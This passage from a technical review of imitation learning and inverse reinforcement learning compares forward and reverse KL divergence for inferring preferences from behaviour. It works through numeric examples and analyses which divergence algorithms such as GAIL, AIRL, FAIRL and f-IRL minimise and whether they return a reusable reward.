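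Suppose a woman drinks exactly three cups of coffee every morning. She makes four decisions a day, three to have a cup and one to stop. A memoryless policy that has another cup with probability 3/4 at each decision also averages three cups, and its state-action frequencies are identical to hers. But the policy stops at exactly three cups on only 11 per cent of mornings and has none on 25 per cent. The forward KL from her trajectories to the policy's is −log 0.105, or 2.25.

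With σ = 1, the inferred reward per cup is log(3/4), about −0.29, because that is the value at which a soft-optimal chooser continues with probability 3/4. This implies that someone who drinks coffee every day mildly dislikes it. The reward is negative because the entropy bonus already gives a soft-optimal chooser a reason to continue. She seems to want three cups, and no reward per cup can express that.

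Pooling people's records causes the same problem. Suppose one café customer stays nine times in ten and another switches nine times in ten. Their combined state-action frequencies are those of somebody who stays half the time, so the inferred preference for staying is zero, which is wrong about both of them. The forward KL between the pooled trajectories and that model's trajectories is about 3.0. Syed and colleagues proved that a mixture of policies can be replaced by a single memoryless policy that earns the same expected reward, whatever the reward is. This is useful for making a robot perform as well as its teachers, but it doesn't help someone find out what each teacher cares about.

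Matching whole trajectories changes little on its own. Under a memoryless model, the likelihood of a record depends only on how often each action occurs in each state, so maximum likelihood gives the same −0.29 per cup and the same zero for the pooled customers. Matching trajectories does help an analyst detect that something is missing, because the trajectory divergence stays at 2.25 even under the best reward. But to see this, the analyst needs enough data to estimate how predictable the person is.

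Adding the relevant history to the state fixes this. If the state includes the number of cups so far, the coffee drinker's choices again depend only on the current state, and her state-action frequencies determine her policy. But it is hard to know which history matters, and including all of it brings back the explosion in the number of sequences.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies attitude to risk, one kind of history-dependence that matters for values. Matching occupancy guarantees the same average total reward, but not the same spread around it. If each cup counts as one unit, the coffee drinker gets three units every day, while her twin's total has the same average but a standard deviation of about 3.5. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step world, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, in which no memoryless policy closely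 matches a particular history-dependent person. Turning any such policy's distribution of total reward into hers requires shifting it by at least 0.5 on average.

They address this by letting the policy depend on the reward accumulated so far. They prove that such a policy can reproduce the person's distribution of total reward exactly, and that rounding the running total keeps the number of cases manageable with a bounded loss of accuracy. However, their main algorithms assume that the reward is already known, so they can reproduce how a person handles risk only after someone has inferred what she values.

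### Reasons to compare states anyway

State matching suits values that concern only outcomes. Someone tidying a room may care where the books end up but not which hand she uses. Ghasemipour and colleagues hypothesise that in the tasks researchers commonly use, reward depends more on the state than on the action. If that holds for the values in question, ignoring actions loses little. It doesn't hold for the café customer, who cares about moving or not moving.

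Demonstrations often don't include a record of actions to match. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that learn without one, gives the example of a person who teaches a robot a task by moving its arm with her hands. Recording the joint angles and the torques she applies can be difficult and is sometimes impossible. Similarly, videos of people don't record their muscle commands. The learner's body may also differ from the demonstrator's. A slow robot cannot repeat a fast robot's actions, or even its exact sequence of states, so some algorithms in the survey match overall state frequencies instead.

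*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies state matching to image generators that start from noise and remove it in small steps. The training data contain real images and noisy versions of them, but no examples of correct denoising actions or complete runs. The method therefore compares distributions of images at intermediate noise levels. Despite the title, it trains the policy directly and does not learn a reward that could explain the outcome it copies. The *f-IRL* algorithm also matches state frequencies, but it does learn a reward.

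When actions are missing but the order of states is known, one can compare transitions, meaning pairs of consecutive states. This solves the café problem completely, since staying shows up as the same café twice in a row. More generally,

KL(state-action pairs) = KL(transitions) + average KL between the actions behind each transition.

The last term measures how much the person and the model differ in the actions they use to get from one state to the next. Yang, Ma and colleagues identified it as the gap between learning with and without recorded actions in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019). *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) proves that it approaches zero in deterministic robot tasks.

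*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) gives two conditions that make the policy unique: transitions must be deterministic, and each must have only one action that could have caused it. People's choices may not meet these conditions. If a commuter can walk or drive to the office and the state records only her location, both actions produce the same transition. Her walking every day would then provide no evidence that she values exercise or dislikes traffic.

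State matching also allows a target that doesn't come from anybody's behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on a pushing task using a target that a short Python script drew as lines and points in space. They acknowledge that the result fell far short of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the task's own reward, but their method used neither a reward function nor a demonstration. The target need not even be achievable, since the policy only has to get as close as it can. *BRAXLINES* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) includes the approach in a toolkit for simulated bodies, under the name "distribution sketching". With this approach, the designer specifies the outcome she wants instead of having it inferred from choices.

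Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that state matching isn't really imitation learning, because it is easy to construct different policies with identical state frequencies. Different policies can also match a target drawn by hand. If a designer asks for equal time in two places, a robot that stays put for long spells and one that moves at nearly every step could both meet her target exactly.

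## When does the direction of the KL divergence change the inferred preference?

The earlier fits all used forward KL, yet the inferred reward changed depending on what was compared. Here we keep the comparison and the choice rule fixed and swap the two distributions in the KL divergence. The simplest case is a single choice from one starting point, because a whole trajectory is then just one state-action pair.

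Both fits are projections. The person's behaviour may lie outside the set of behaviours that the model can produce, and the fit picks the nearest member of that set. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls the forward-KL fit the moment projection and the reverse-KL fit the information projection. The two fits differ when the person's behaviour has several modes (separate peaks of probability). *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023), a paper on teaching varied skills by demonstration, says that the moment projection averages over modes the model cannot represent, while the information projection ignores them. This is why forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

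### When some reward fits exactly

If some reward in the class reproduces her behaviour exactly, the direction of the KL divergence does not affect which rewards fit best. Both divergences are zero when the predicted behaviour matches hers and positive otherwise, so each is minimised by every reward that reproduces her behaviour, and by no others.

The direction also matters little when the fit is nearly exact. By Pinsker's inequality, no outcome's probability under the model can differ from its probability under the person by more than √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.001 allows a gap of at most 2.2 percentage points. This bound holds for both directions, because the size of the gap doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, wrongly presents it as a guarantee that forward KL gives and reverse KL cannot.

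The two objectives can still differ on the way to the minimum. Adversarial IRL's inventors justified its reward updates by relating them to the gradient of the forward-KL objective. Arenz and Neumann (2020) argue in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that the gradients coincide only once the algorithm has converged, and then only if the model matches the demonstrations perfectly. The justification therefore doesn't establish which divergence the algorithm minimises when the match is poor.

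### Two daughters

A woman lives halfway between two towns and has a daughter in each. The western town is at position −1, her home is at 0 and the eastern town is at 1. Over 200 weekends she goes west 99 times, stays at home twice and goes east 99 times, so the probabilities are 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495.

Suppose the system can represent only rewards of the form θ × position, where the slope θ is the value to her of being one step further east. Under the exponential choice rule the model is

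P(x) = exp(θx) / (exp(−θ) + 1 + exp(θ)).

No slope reproduces her weekend choices, because a positive slope makes east the most likely destination, a negative slope makes west the most likely, and a slope of zero makes all three equally likely.

Forward KL matches her average position, which is zero, so the best slope is zero. The system infers that she doesn't care where she is and predicts that she will stay at home on a third of her weekends.

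Reverse KL can be written as

KL(model || person) = −Σ model(x) log person(x) − H(model),

so a good fit needs the model to go where she often goes and also to keep its entropy high. With a slope of zero the model spends a third of its weekends at home, where log person(x) is −4.6. Tilting the slope either way moves those weekends into one of the towns, at the price of some entropy. The best compromise is a slope of 3.46 or −3.46, and by symmetry the two are equally good.

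| Inferred reward | Predicted west / home / east | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0 | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 0.356 | 0.905 |
| Slope 3.46 | 0.1% / 3.0% / 96.9% | 2.750 | 0.678 |
| Slope −3.46 | 96.9% / 3.0% / 0.1% | 2.750 | 0.678 |
| Slope 0, plus 3.90 for either town | 49.5% / 1.0% / 49.5% | 0 | 0 |

From the same 200 weekends, one system infers indifference and the other infers a strong preference for one side, with each step in that direction multiplying the odds by about 32. Which side the second system favours depends on where its search started.

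Both inferred preferences are wrong because the original reward class could not represent that she wants to be with a daughter and doesn't mind which. The last row of the table adds a second term to the reward, β × position², which can represent this because it is the same for both towns and zero at home. Both directions then recover the same reward, with a slope of zero and β = log(0.495/0.01), about 3.90, so the disagreement came entirely from the original reward class.

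A slight imbalance in her choices makes the contrast sharper. Suppose she goes west 94 times and east 104 times, again with two weekends at home. With the squared term included, east is worth 0.10 more to her than west. With the slope alone, the difference is 0.15 under forward KL and 7.1 under reverse KL. The reverse KL figure is so large because the model has to favour one direction strongly, and even a slight majority determines which.

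### Why one fit averages and the other chooses

Forward KL matches only averages here, so a woman who stayed at home every weekend would get the same slope of zero as one who never did. In *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction*, Bec, Le Corre and Garivier (2026) replace entropy with other smooth f-divergences to select a distribution with given averages. They prove that forward KL is the only smooth f-divergence for which the best fit within the resulting family always has the person's averages, whatever features are averaged.

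Their illustrations also use the positions −1, 0 and 1 and include reverse KL as a counterexample, but they change the family of distributions along with the divergence. The family paired with reverse KL uses a different choice rule, in which probability is inversely proportional to a linear function of position. The two-daughters example keeps the exponential rule for both fits, and reverse KL still fails to match the average. At a slope of 3.46, the model's average position is 0.97, while hers is 0.

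For reverse KL there is an exact formula in an idealised case. *CoDMD* (2026), on fast video generation, considers a target made of several components that don't overlap, with weights π₁, π₂ and so on. If a model Q stays entirely inside component j, then

KL(Q || target) = KL(Q || component j) − log πⱼ.

If the model can reproduce any one component perfectly but no combination of them, the first term is zero and the divergence is smallest when the model matches the heaviest component. For the woman's weekends, going east every time gives a divergence of −log 0.495, or 0.703. The slope of 3.46 gives a slightly lower divergence, 0.678, because a few weekends at home increase the entropy by more than they worsen the fit.

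A model that collapses onto one mode incurs a penalty from the outcomes it keeps, which is the −log πⱼ in the formula. For a model that never takes the commuter's river road, this penalty is log 2. *TMPO* describes the collapse as carrying no penalty, but that is true only of each omitted outcome taken alone, whose term in the sum is zero.

The formula also implies that a mode-seeking system can infer the less common of two habits. Suppose two habits make up 60 and 40 per cent of someone's behaviour. Their values of −log π differ by 0.41, so the system infers the rarer habit if the reward class fits it better by more than 0.41. The system then selects the habit that the designer's features describe most easily, which may be neither the most frequent nor the most important to her.

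### Misspecification is not enough

The two directions can nearly agree even when no reward fits the choices exactly. Suppose the woman goes west on 20 per cent of weekends, stays at home on 30 and goes east on 50. No slope reproduces this, because the ratio of east to home (1.67) would have to equal the ratio of home to west (1.50). But the misfit is small and the distribution has only one peak, so forward KL gives a slope of 0.4661 and reverse KL gives 0.4663.

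Two peaks may not be enough either. Return to the symmetric case and let a be the logarithm of how many times likelier each town is than home. For small slopes, reverse KL changes from its value at zero by about

(3 − a) θ² / 9.

If a is less than 3, any tilt makes the fit worse, and the full expression has its only minimum at zero. If a is more than 3, zero becomes a peak with a minimum on each side. So the fitted model favours one town only when each town is more than e³ (about 20) times as likely as home, meaning she stays at home on fewer than 2.4 per cent of weekends.

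With five weekends at home out of 200 and the rest split evenly, reverse KL gives a slope of zero, as forward KL does. With four, it gives 2.07 or −2.07, so a difference of one weekend changes the result from no preference to a strong preference for an arbitrary side. A designer who sees two reverse-KL runs return opposite values from the same record should suspect that the reward class is missing a term. Forward KL gives no such warning, because the likelihood has a single peak at zero and every run returns zero.

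### The bandit and the grid

Ke and colleagues tested both directions on two small problems they could compute exactly. The first is a bandit, a task with one state and a single choice, here among actions a, b and c. The demonstrator picks a and b equally often and never picks c. The learner has three available policies: A always picks a, B always picks b, and M picks a and b with probability 0.28 each and c with probability 0.44.

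Forward KL is log(0.5/0.28), or 0.58, for M, and infinite for A and B because each omits something the demonstrator does. Reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69, for A and B, and infinite for M because M includes c, which the demonstrator never does. Forward KL therefore selects M and reverse KL selects a single mode, as Ke and colleagues report. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also selects M, at 0.184 against 0.216 for A and B, but this depends on M's value of 0.28. At 0.25 they would tie, and below that Jensen-Shannon would select a single mode too. Ke and colleagues varied this setting and also found Jensen-Shannon between the two KL directions.

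The second problem is a 3 × 3 grid with an undesirable centre square, which the demonstrator goes round on either side. In each square the learner chooses to move up, right, down or left, with noise in its control (0.14) and in its movements (0.15). Ke and colleagues enumerated every policy and computed its long-run frequencies. Reverse KL selected a policy that goes right, round one side, while forward KL and Jensen-Shannon selected one that goes up, between the two routes.

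They then replaced enumeration with policy gradients, which improve an adjustable policy in small steps, as one has to in larger problems. In the bandit, this produced the following choices:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Forward KL | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Ke and colleagues emphasise the first two columns, where reverse KL settles mostly on a and forward KL keeps a and b equal. In the third column, 17 per cent of the reverse-KL policy's choices are still the action that the demonstrator never takes, compared with 22 per cent under forward KL. Both policies therefore have infinite true reverse KL. Their algorithm minimises an estimated lower bound, which stays finite, and the adjustable policy has only one parameter. Reverse KL collapsed cleanly in the enumerated bandit, but here it produced a lopsided policy that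 takes the bad action only modestly less often than the forward-KL policy does.

In a follow-up, *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) also had trouble with optimisation. They varied the f-divergence for demonstrations without recorded actions and found training prone to numerical instability. They report that the algorithm outperformed their baselines on low-dimensional control tasks, but only after they changed how it represents the divergence.

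None of these experiments inferred a reward, but the exponential choice rule can convert the bandit policies into rewards. The demonstrator picks a and b equally often and never picks c. The reverse-KL policy implies that the reward for a is log(0.77/0.06), or about 2.6 units, higher than the reward for b. The forward-KL policy correctly implies that a and b have equal rewards, but that these are only 0.57 units higher than the reward for c. If each action had its own freely adjustable reward, minimising the divergence in either direction could match her choices arbitrarily closely.

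### Is it safer to collapse?

Ke and colleagues argue that when a perfect fit is impossible, one should choose the divergence by the kind of error it produces. Their example is a driver who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. If the learner's steering must follow a single bell curve of fixed width, forward KL centres the curve between left and right, and the car hits the tree. Reverse KL centres it near one side, and the car steers around the tree on that side, as the driver often did.

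This argument is convincing for copying a driver. Going left and going right get her the same thing, so a car that always goes left loses nothing she cares about. Controller designers have similar reasons for wanting a system to commit to one option. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey of methods that plan by sampling possible action sequences, notes that covering methods eventually settle on one option as the situation unfolds. That can be too slow in a changing environment, where reverse KL can prevent "dangerous hesitation". *MAD-OPD* (2026), on training one language model from others, recommends reverse KL for writing code, where half of one correct program followed by half of another is useless. It recommends Jensen-Shannon for tasks in which several sequences of actions are acceptable.

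A reward also has to predict choices when circumstances change, as when the commuter's bridge closed. Suppose the system has inferred a slope of 3.46 from the woman's weekends, and then the railway east closes. She can now stay at home, worth 0, or visit her other daughter in the western town, worth −3.46. The system predicts that she will stay at home 97 per cent of the time, whereas the reward with the squared term predicts that she will visit her daughter 98 per cent of the time. Forward KL's slope of zero gives even odds, which is a poor prediction but doesn't favour the wrong option.

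The same thing happens in the driving example if the system infers a reward from the driver's steering instead of copying it. Suppose left is at −1, the tree is at 0 and right is at 1, and the inferred reward falls from left to right. The car avoids the tree while the left is open, but once something blocks the left, the tree has a higher reward than the right. The collapse made the car's behaviour safe on the old road, even though the reward included no penalty for hitting trees.

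The case for collapsing to one mode weakens further when the modes are distinct values. Ke and colleagues list differences in preferences among demonstrators as one source of multiple modes, alongside indifference and imprecise controls, and say that a single mode suffices in many such settings. One mode is enough to complete a task, but whether it is enough for the woman depends on what she wants from the visits, which we can't tell from her weekend frequencies. If she only wants a daughter's company each weekend, an assistant that always books the train east serves her nearly as well as her own choices do. Under the reward with the squared term, it earns 3.78 per weekend at a slope of 3.46, compared with 3.86 for her own choices and 2.60 for the forward-KL model. But if she wants to stay close to both daughters, the assistant neglects one of the two things she cares about. If the two modes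 come from different people, it ignores one person's preferences entirely.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says mode-seeking is attractive because one may want to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others. That is reasonable if somebody has decided which aspects to discard, but minimising reverse KL selects them by their probability weight and how easily the model can fit them. When a system needs to commit to one option, an engineer can avoid inferring a false preference by first inferring a reward rich enough to represent both options, then training a policy to pick one.

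### The reverse chain rule

For sequences of choices, reverse KL over trajectories splits into single choices as forward KL does. Ke and colleagues prove that when the person and the model are in the same world,

KL(model || person) is the sum over steps t of the average KL(π_model(· | s) || π_person(· | s)), where the average is over the states s the model is in at step t.

The transition terms cancel as before, but the forward version averages over the states the person is in.

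For the walker at the two corners, the forward-KL fit to trajectories averaged her left-turn probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 and gave θ = 0.85. Everyone reaches both corners, so the weights are equal and only the order of the two distributions inside each KL matters. Reverse KL averages her log-odds of 0 and 2.20 instead, which gives θ = 1.10 and a modelled left-turn probability of 0.75.

The two directions disagree here without any collapse, and the disagreement grows as her choices become more certain. If she turned left 99 times in 100 at the second corner, forward KL would give 1.07 and reverse KL 2.30. With reverse KL, a single choice that she almost always makes the same way can dominate the inferred reward, even though the difference between 90 and 99 per cent may come from a handful of observations.

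The change in weighting matters too. Suppose that when the woman with two daughters stays at home, she either gardens or goes to the cinema. She stayed at home on two of 200 weekends, so the choice between gardening and the cinema has a weight of 0.01 in the forward sum. In the reverse sum, its weight is the model's frequency of staying at home, which is a third when the slope is zero.

Computing that term also requires the probability that she takes each action, but a record contains only what she did. Forward KL avoids this problem because the part of it that depends only on the person doesn't affect the fit. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identifies the demonstrator's unknown density as the obstacle to minimising reverse KL directly. The usual solution is to train a classifier to distinguish her behaviour from the model's, then estimate the ratio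 of probabilities from its output. Unlike a maximum likelihood fit to recorded actions, this requires sampling new behaviour from the model throughout training.

Alternatively, one can estimate her policy first and measure the divergence to the estimate, but the result depends heavily on how confident the estimate is. Suppose the model's steering angle follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate of hers has the same centre. If the estimate's standard deviation is 0.1, the reverse KL is 47. At 0.01, it is about 5,000. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows the effect in training. The experiment fixed an estimated policy's average actions at a level that achieves 60 per cent of the best performance and varied only the policy's spread. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded, and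 learning slowed or failed.

Ke and colleagues propose interactive algorithms in which the model acts and the demonstrator says what she would do in each state it reaches. They prove a bound on the resulting reverse KL, but it assumes that she takes every action in every state with a probability of at least c. The bound multiplies errors in the estimated ratios by 1 + 1/c. If her rarest action has a probability of 1 per cent, the multiplier is 101.

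*UOPD* (2026), a method for training a student language model from a teacher model, uses both directions. It applies reverse KL to the student's actions that it keeps, and forward KL to the teacher's corrections so that the student also learns behaviour it would rarely produce itself. A teacher model can supply probabilities for every action in any state, but a person can only guess what she would do in a situation she rarely faces, such as a weekend at home. The system then treats that guess as one of her choices.

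## Which divergence do the main algorithms minimise, and do they return a reward?

Most of the best-known imitation algorithms use a classifier to estimate the ratio of the person's probabilities to the model's. This works well for copying behaviour, but once the copy is good, the classifier contains no reward unless the designer has given it a special structure.

### Estimating the ratio

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy acts for a while, and a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the person's. The discriminator outputs D, the probability that a given pair came from the person. The policy receives a reward for pairs that resemble the person's and is updated to earn more of it. The method is called "adversarial" because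 the policy improves by producing pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the person's.

If the classifier sees equal numbers of samples from both sides, its best possible output is

D = person / (person + model), so that D / (1 − D) = person / model = u.

At home, the commuter splits 50/50 between the bridge and the river road. If a model splits 90/10, the best classifier gives D = 0.36 for the bridge and D = 0.83 for the river road. The ratio u is then 0.56 for the bridge and 5 for the river road.

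GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between state-action occupancies, along with a bonus for causal entropy. Ghasemipour and colleagues generalised it to other f-divergences with an algorithm they call f-MAX. For each f, the policy trains on a different score,

score(u) = u f′(u) − f(u).

| Divergence | Score, up to scale and a constant | Bridge | River road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u | 0.56 | 5.00 |
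| Reverse KL | log u | −0.59 | 1.61 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(1 + u) | 0.44 | 1.79 |

All three scores are higher for the river road, which the model takes too rarely, so a policy trained to increase any of them moves towards the commuter's own split. The scores weight large gaps differently. When the person does something 500 times as often as the model, the forward-KL score is 500 and the other two are about 6.2.

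Ghasemipour and colleagues exclude forward KL from f-MAX because they say the policy's average score is always 1 and so provides no training signal. But the average is 1 only for the policy that produced the classifier's samples. In the example, that policy averages 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. With the classifier held fixed, a policy that splits 80/20 would average 1.44, so the score does provide a training signal, and in the right direction.

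FAIRL, the proposed substitute, uses the score −u log u. The justification given is that the score's average under the current policy equals minus the forward KL, or −0.511 here. But the individual scores are 0.33 for the bridge and −8.05 for the river road. With these scores, moving from 90/10 to 80/20 lowers the average to −1.35, and always taking the bridge raises it to 0.33. The policy therefore learns to avoid the river road, which the commuter takes half the time.

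This happens because −u log u rises with u only up to 1/e, about 0.37, and then falls. FAIRL can draw a policy away from behaviour the person rarely shows, but close to a match it pushes the policy the wrong way. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that the score gives a large penalty to actions the person takes more often than the policy does. They interpret the net effect as covering her behaviour from the outside inwards. So FAIRL's objective has the value of forward KL, but training a policy on its scores doesn't follow forward KL's gradient.

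### Why a converged classifier contains no reward

If GAIL succeeds, the policy behaves exactly as the person does. No classifier can then separate the two, so D is one half everywhere, u is 1 everywhere and every action has the same score. A new policy trained on this score with an entropy bonus would choose at random. Scores from earlier in training didn't record her values either, because they showed only where the policy at that point differed from her.

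Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by writing the policy into the classifier:

D = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ).

The system already has π, so the classifier only has to learn f. When D reaches one half, exp f must equal π, and f is then the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities, a usable reward that fits her exactly. The resulting algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies single state-action pairs, as GAIL does. An earlier version classified whole trajectories, but Fu and colleagues found that its classifier overfitted and gave the policy little to learn from. On a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", the trajectory version scored 461 and AIRL 1,239, compared with the demonstrator's 1,538.

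Log-probabilities make a poor reward when the world changes. Suppose a lobby's left door leads to a garden and its right door to a car park. A woman goes left nine times in ten, so f is log 0.9 for left and log 0.1 for right. If a builder swaps the two destinations, a policy trained on f still goes left nine times in ten, which now takes it to the car park. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the world's dynamics.

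To get a reward for places instead of doors, they split f into two parts,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. The function h absorbs the value of wherever an action leads, and g is the reward they keep. If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has a single outcome, g can equal the true reward up to a constant, under conditions that concern identifiability and not the divergence.

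They tested this in small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where only state 0 carried a reward. When g could depend only on states, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it in a new world with different transitions did as well as one trained on the true reward. When g could also depend on actions, the policy did only slightly better than chance. But on a task with a two-legged running robot, the "half-cheetah", restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

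### The dispute over AIRL

Three papers give different accounts of what AIRL minimises, and a fourth rejects all of the accounts it considers. Write ∂f for the derivative of f with respect to the reward's weights. The classifier's training moves the weights in the direction

E_person[ (1 − D) ∂f ] − E_model[ D ∂f ],

where E_person and E_model are averages over the person's and the model's state-action pairs. Fu and colleagues rearrange this into the maximum likelihood gradient, E_person[∂f] − E_model[∂f]. They treat the second average as an importance-sampling estimate, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to stand in for another. On their account AIRL solves the same problem as maximum causal entropy IRL, and so minimises forward KL over trajectories.

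Ghasemipour and colleagues start from the reward that AIRL's policy trains on, log D − log(1 − D). When the classifier D is optimal, this equals log u, the reverse-KL score. They conclude that AIRL minimises reverse KL between state-action occupancies.

Tianwei Ni and colleagues reject both accounts in *f-IRL*. Against Fu and colleagues, they show that the importance weights are correct only when the policy already matches the person's. Against Ghasemipour and colleagues, they work out what the best possible classifier implies when it has AIRL's structure:

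f = log(person / model) + log π.

This f changes whenever the policy does, so they argue that it cannot be a fixed reward.

Arenz and Neumann derive the same formula but draw the opposite conclusion. In their setup, the classifier computes f from the previous policy, and the next policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus. They prove that, if the classifier is accurate, any improvement on this objective also lowers the reverse KL between state-action occupancies, however much the policy changes. The classifier recomputes f each round, so f's dependence on the previous policy does no harm. Once the occupancies match exactly, f settles at the person's log-probabilities.

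All four papers agree about the case where some reward reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. Their disagreement matters when no reward does, and the answer then depends on what the designer has restricted. In the example of the woman with a daughter in each town, with rewards restricted to the form θ × position, forward KL gave a slope of zero and reverse KL gave 3.46 or −3.46.

Suppose first that f can take any value but the policy must have the exponential form with a single slope. For a single choice, the formula above reduces to f = log person(x), whatever the current policy is. The policy then maximises the average of log person(x) plus its own entropy, which is the same as minimising reverse KL. Its slope ends up at 3.46 or −3.46, as Ghasemipour and colleagues' reading implies.

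Now restrict the reward instead, so that f = θ × position + c, and let the policy become soft-optimal for it. At the resting point exp f equals the policy, D is one half for every destination, and the classifier's gradient for θ is

½ × (her average position − the model's average position).

This is half the maximum likelihood gradient, and it is zero only when the averages agree, at a slope of zero. If we start from a slope of 3.46 and fully retrain the classifier and the policy in each round, the slope falls to 1.27, then 0.31, then 0.06. AIRL therefore reaches the forward-KL answer. The classifier then outputs one half everywhere, even though the model predicts staying at home on a third of weekends and the woman stays at home on one in a hundred. An f with only a slope and a constant cannot express that difference.

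The critics are right that the importance weights are wrong without a perfect match, so AIRL doesn't follow the forward-KL gradient before reaching one. But the gradients agree, up to a factor of two, as soon as exp f equals the policy, which is a weaker condition than Arenz and Neumann's requirement that the model match the demonstrations perfectly. The argument extends to sequences of choices when each action has one outcome, later rewards aren't discounted and h can take any value. The maximum likelihood reward is then a stationary point for AIRL, although training isn't guaranteed to reach it.

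Reverse KL describes AIRL better when the goal is to copy a driver, because people doing that usually restrict the policy, for instance to a single bell curve over steering angles. Forward KL describes it better when the goal is to infer values, because the restriction is then on the reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still introduces AIRL as a maximum likelihood method, which is defensible for inferring values.

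### Methods without an adversary

Arenz and Neumann's analysis also produced a method of its own, non-adversarial imitation learning. Let π̃ be the previous policy and u the person's occupancy divided by that policy's. The new policy maximises the average of

log u + log π̃ − log π.

The last two terms are a KL penalty for moving away from π̃. This penalty allows large policy updates, whereas GAIL needs small ones because its classifier's ratios are valid only for the policy it was trained on. Arenz and Neumann admit that their algorithms are so similar to adversarial ones that practical differences are hard to show.

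They also built a version that learns from recorded demonstrations alone, without letting the model act. It draws on ValueDICE, a method by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues that minimises reverse KL between state-action occupancies. This normally requires samples of the model's behaviour, but ValueDICE rewrites the average over that behaviour in terms of a value function at the starting states, which can be taken from the demonstrations. The implied reward is still the log ratio, so it becomes constant once the match is perfect, as in GAIL.

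In tests on four simulated robots, Arenz and Neumann's version seemed to outperform ValueDICE, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. They left out the regularisation that often helps adversarial methods, and they started both policies from behavioural cloning. Their own method failed to learn from a random start with the settings they chose.

### Adjusting the reward directly

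State marginal matching, which Lisa Lee and colleagues proposed in 2019 to make robots explore, minimises reverse KL between the policy's state frequencies and a target probability density supplied by the designer. The algorithm alternates between training a policy and fitting a second density to the states visited so far, and it keeps an average over past policies. Ni and colleagues point out that it returns a mixture of policies rather than a single reward that would produce the behaviour.

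Their own algorithm, f-IRL, also compares state frequencies but adjusts a reward directly. They work out how the divergence changes when each weight in the reward changes. With σ as the size of the entropy bonus and T as the number of steps, the gradient is

∇ D_f = −(1 / σT) × cov( Σ score(u(s)), Σ ∇r(s) ).

Both sums run over the states in one trajectory, and the covariance is taken over the model's trajectories. The ratio u(s) is how often the person visits state s divided by how often the model does. The score is the same function as in f-MAX. To reduce the divergence, the algorithm raises the reward of states that tend to occur in high-scoring trajectories, which are those that pass through states the person visits more than the model does.

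The formula is easy to check for a single step. Let the bridge and the river road be two states, each with its own reward, and again compare a 90/10 model with the 50/50 commuter. With σ = 1, the forward-KL gradient raises the river road's reward in proportion to 0.40, which is her frequency minus the model's (0.50 − 0.10) and therefore also the maximum likelihood gradient. Reverse KL gives 0.20, a step in the same direction but half as large.

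On longer trajectories, a state can gain reward just because it lies on the way to a state the model visits too rarely. The method still misses the preference of the café customer who usually stays put, because her state frequencies already match those of a model that switches half the time. Every u is 1, so the covariance is zero and the reward doesn't change.

Reverse KL has a practical advantage here, because a designer can specify how desirable each state is relative to the others without making the numbers sum to one. Multiplying the target density by a constant adds the same amount to every log u, and adding a constant doesn't change a covariance.

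The covariance also has a weakness, because it uses only trajectories that the model produces. If these never come near the states the person visits, the gradient contains little information. Ni and colleagues therefore mix in an equal share of demonstrations when they have them. They acknowledge that this biases the gradient until the two distributions match. When no reward in the class fits exactly, the distributions never match, so the practical version of f-IRL doesn't quite minimise the f-divergence it is named after. Ni and colleagues make a similar complaint about AIRL.

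| Method | What it compares | Divergence | Source of the ratio | Reusable reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | State-action pairs | Jensen-Shannon | Ordinary classifier | No |
| f-MAX | State-action pairs or states | Any f-divergence; its inventors exclude forward KL | Ordinary classifier | No |
| FAIRL | State-action pairs | Forward KL in value, but not in gradient | Ordinary classifier | No |
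| AIRL | State-action pairs | Disputed; forward KL at rest if only the reward is restricted, reverse KL if only the policy is | Classifier that contains the policy | Yes |
| Non-adversarial imitation learning | State-action pairs | Reverse KL | Classifier trained on the previous policy | Yes, but tied to the dynamics unless restricted |
| ValueDICE | State-action pairs | Reverse KL | Value function fitted to demonstrations | No |
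| State marginal matching | States | Reverse KL | Target density and a fitted density | No |
| f-IRL | States | Any differentiable f-divergence | Classifier or fitted density | Yes |

### Copying simulated robots

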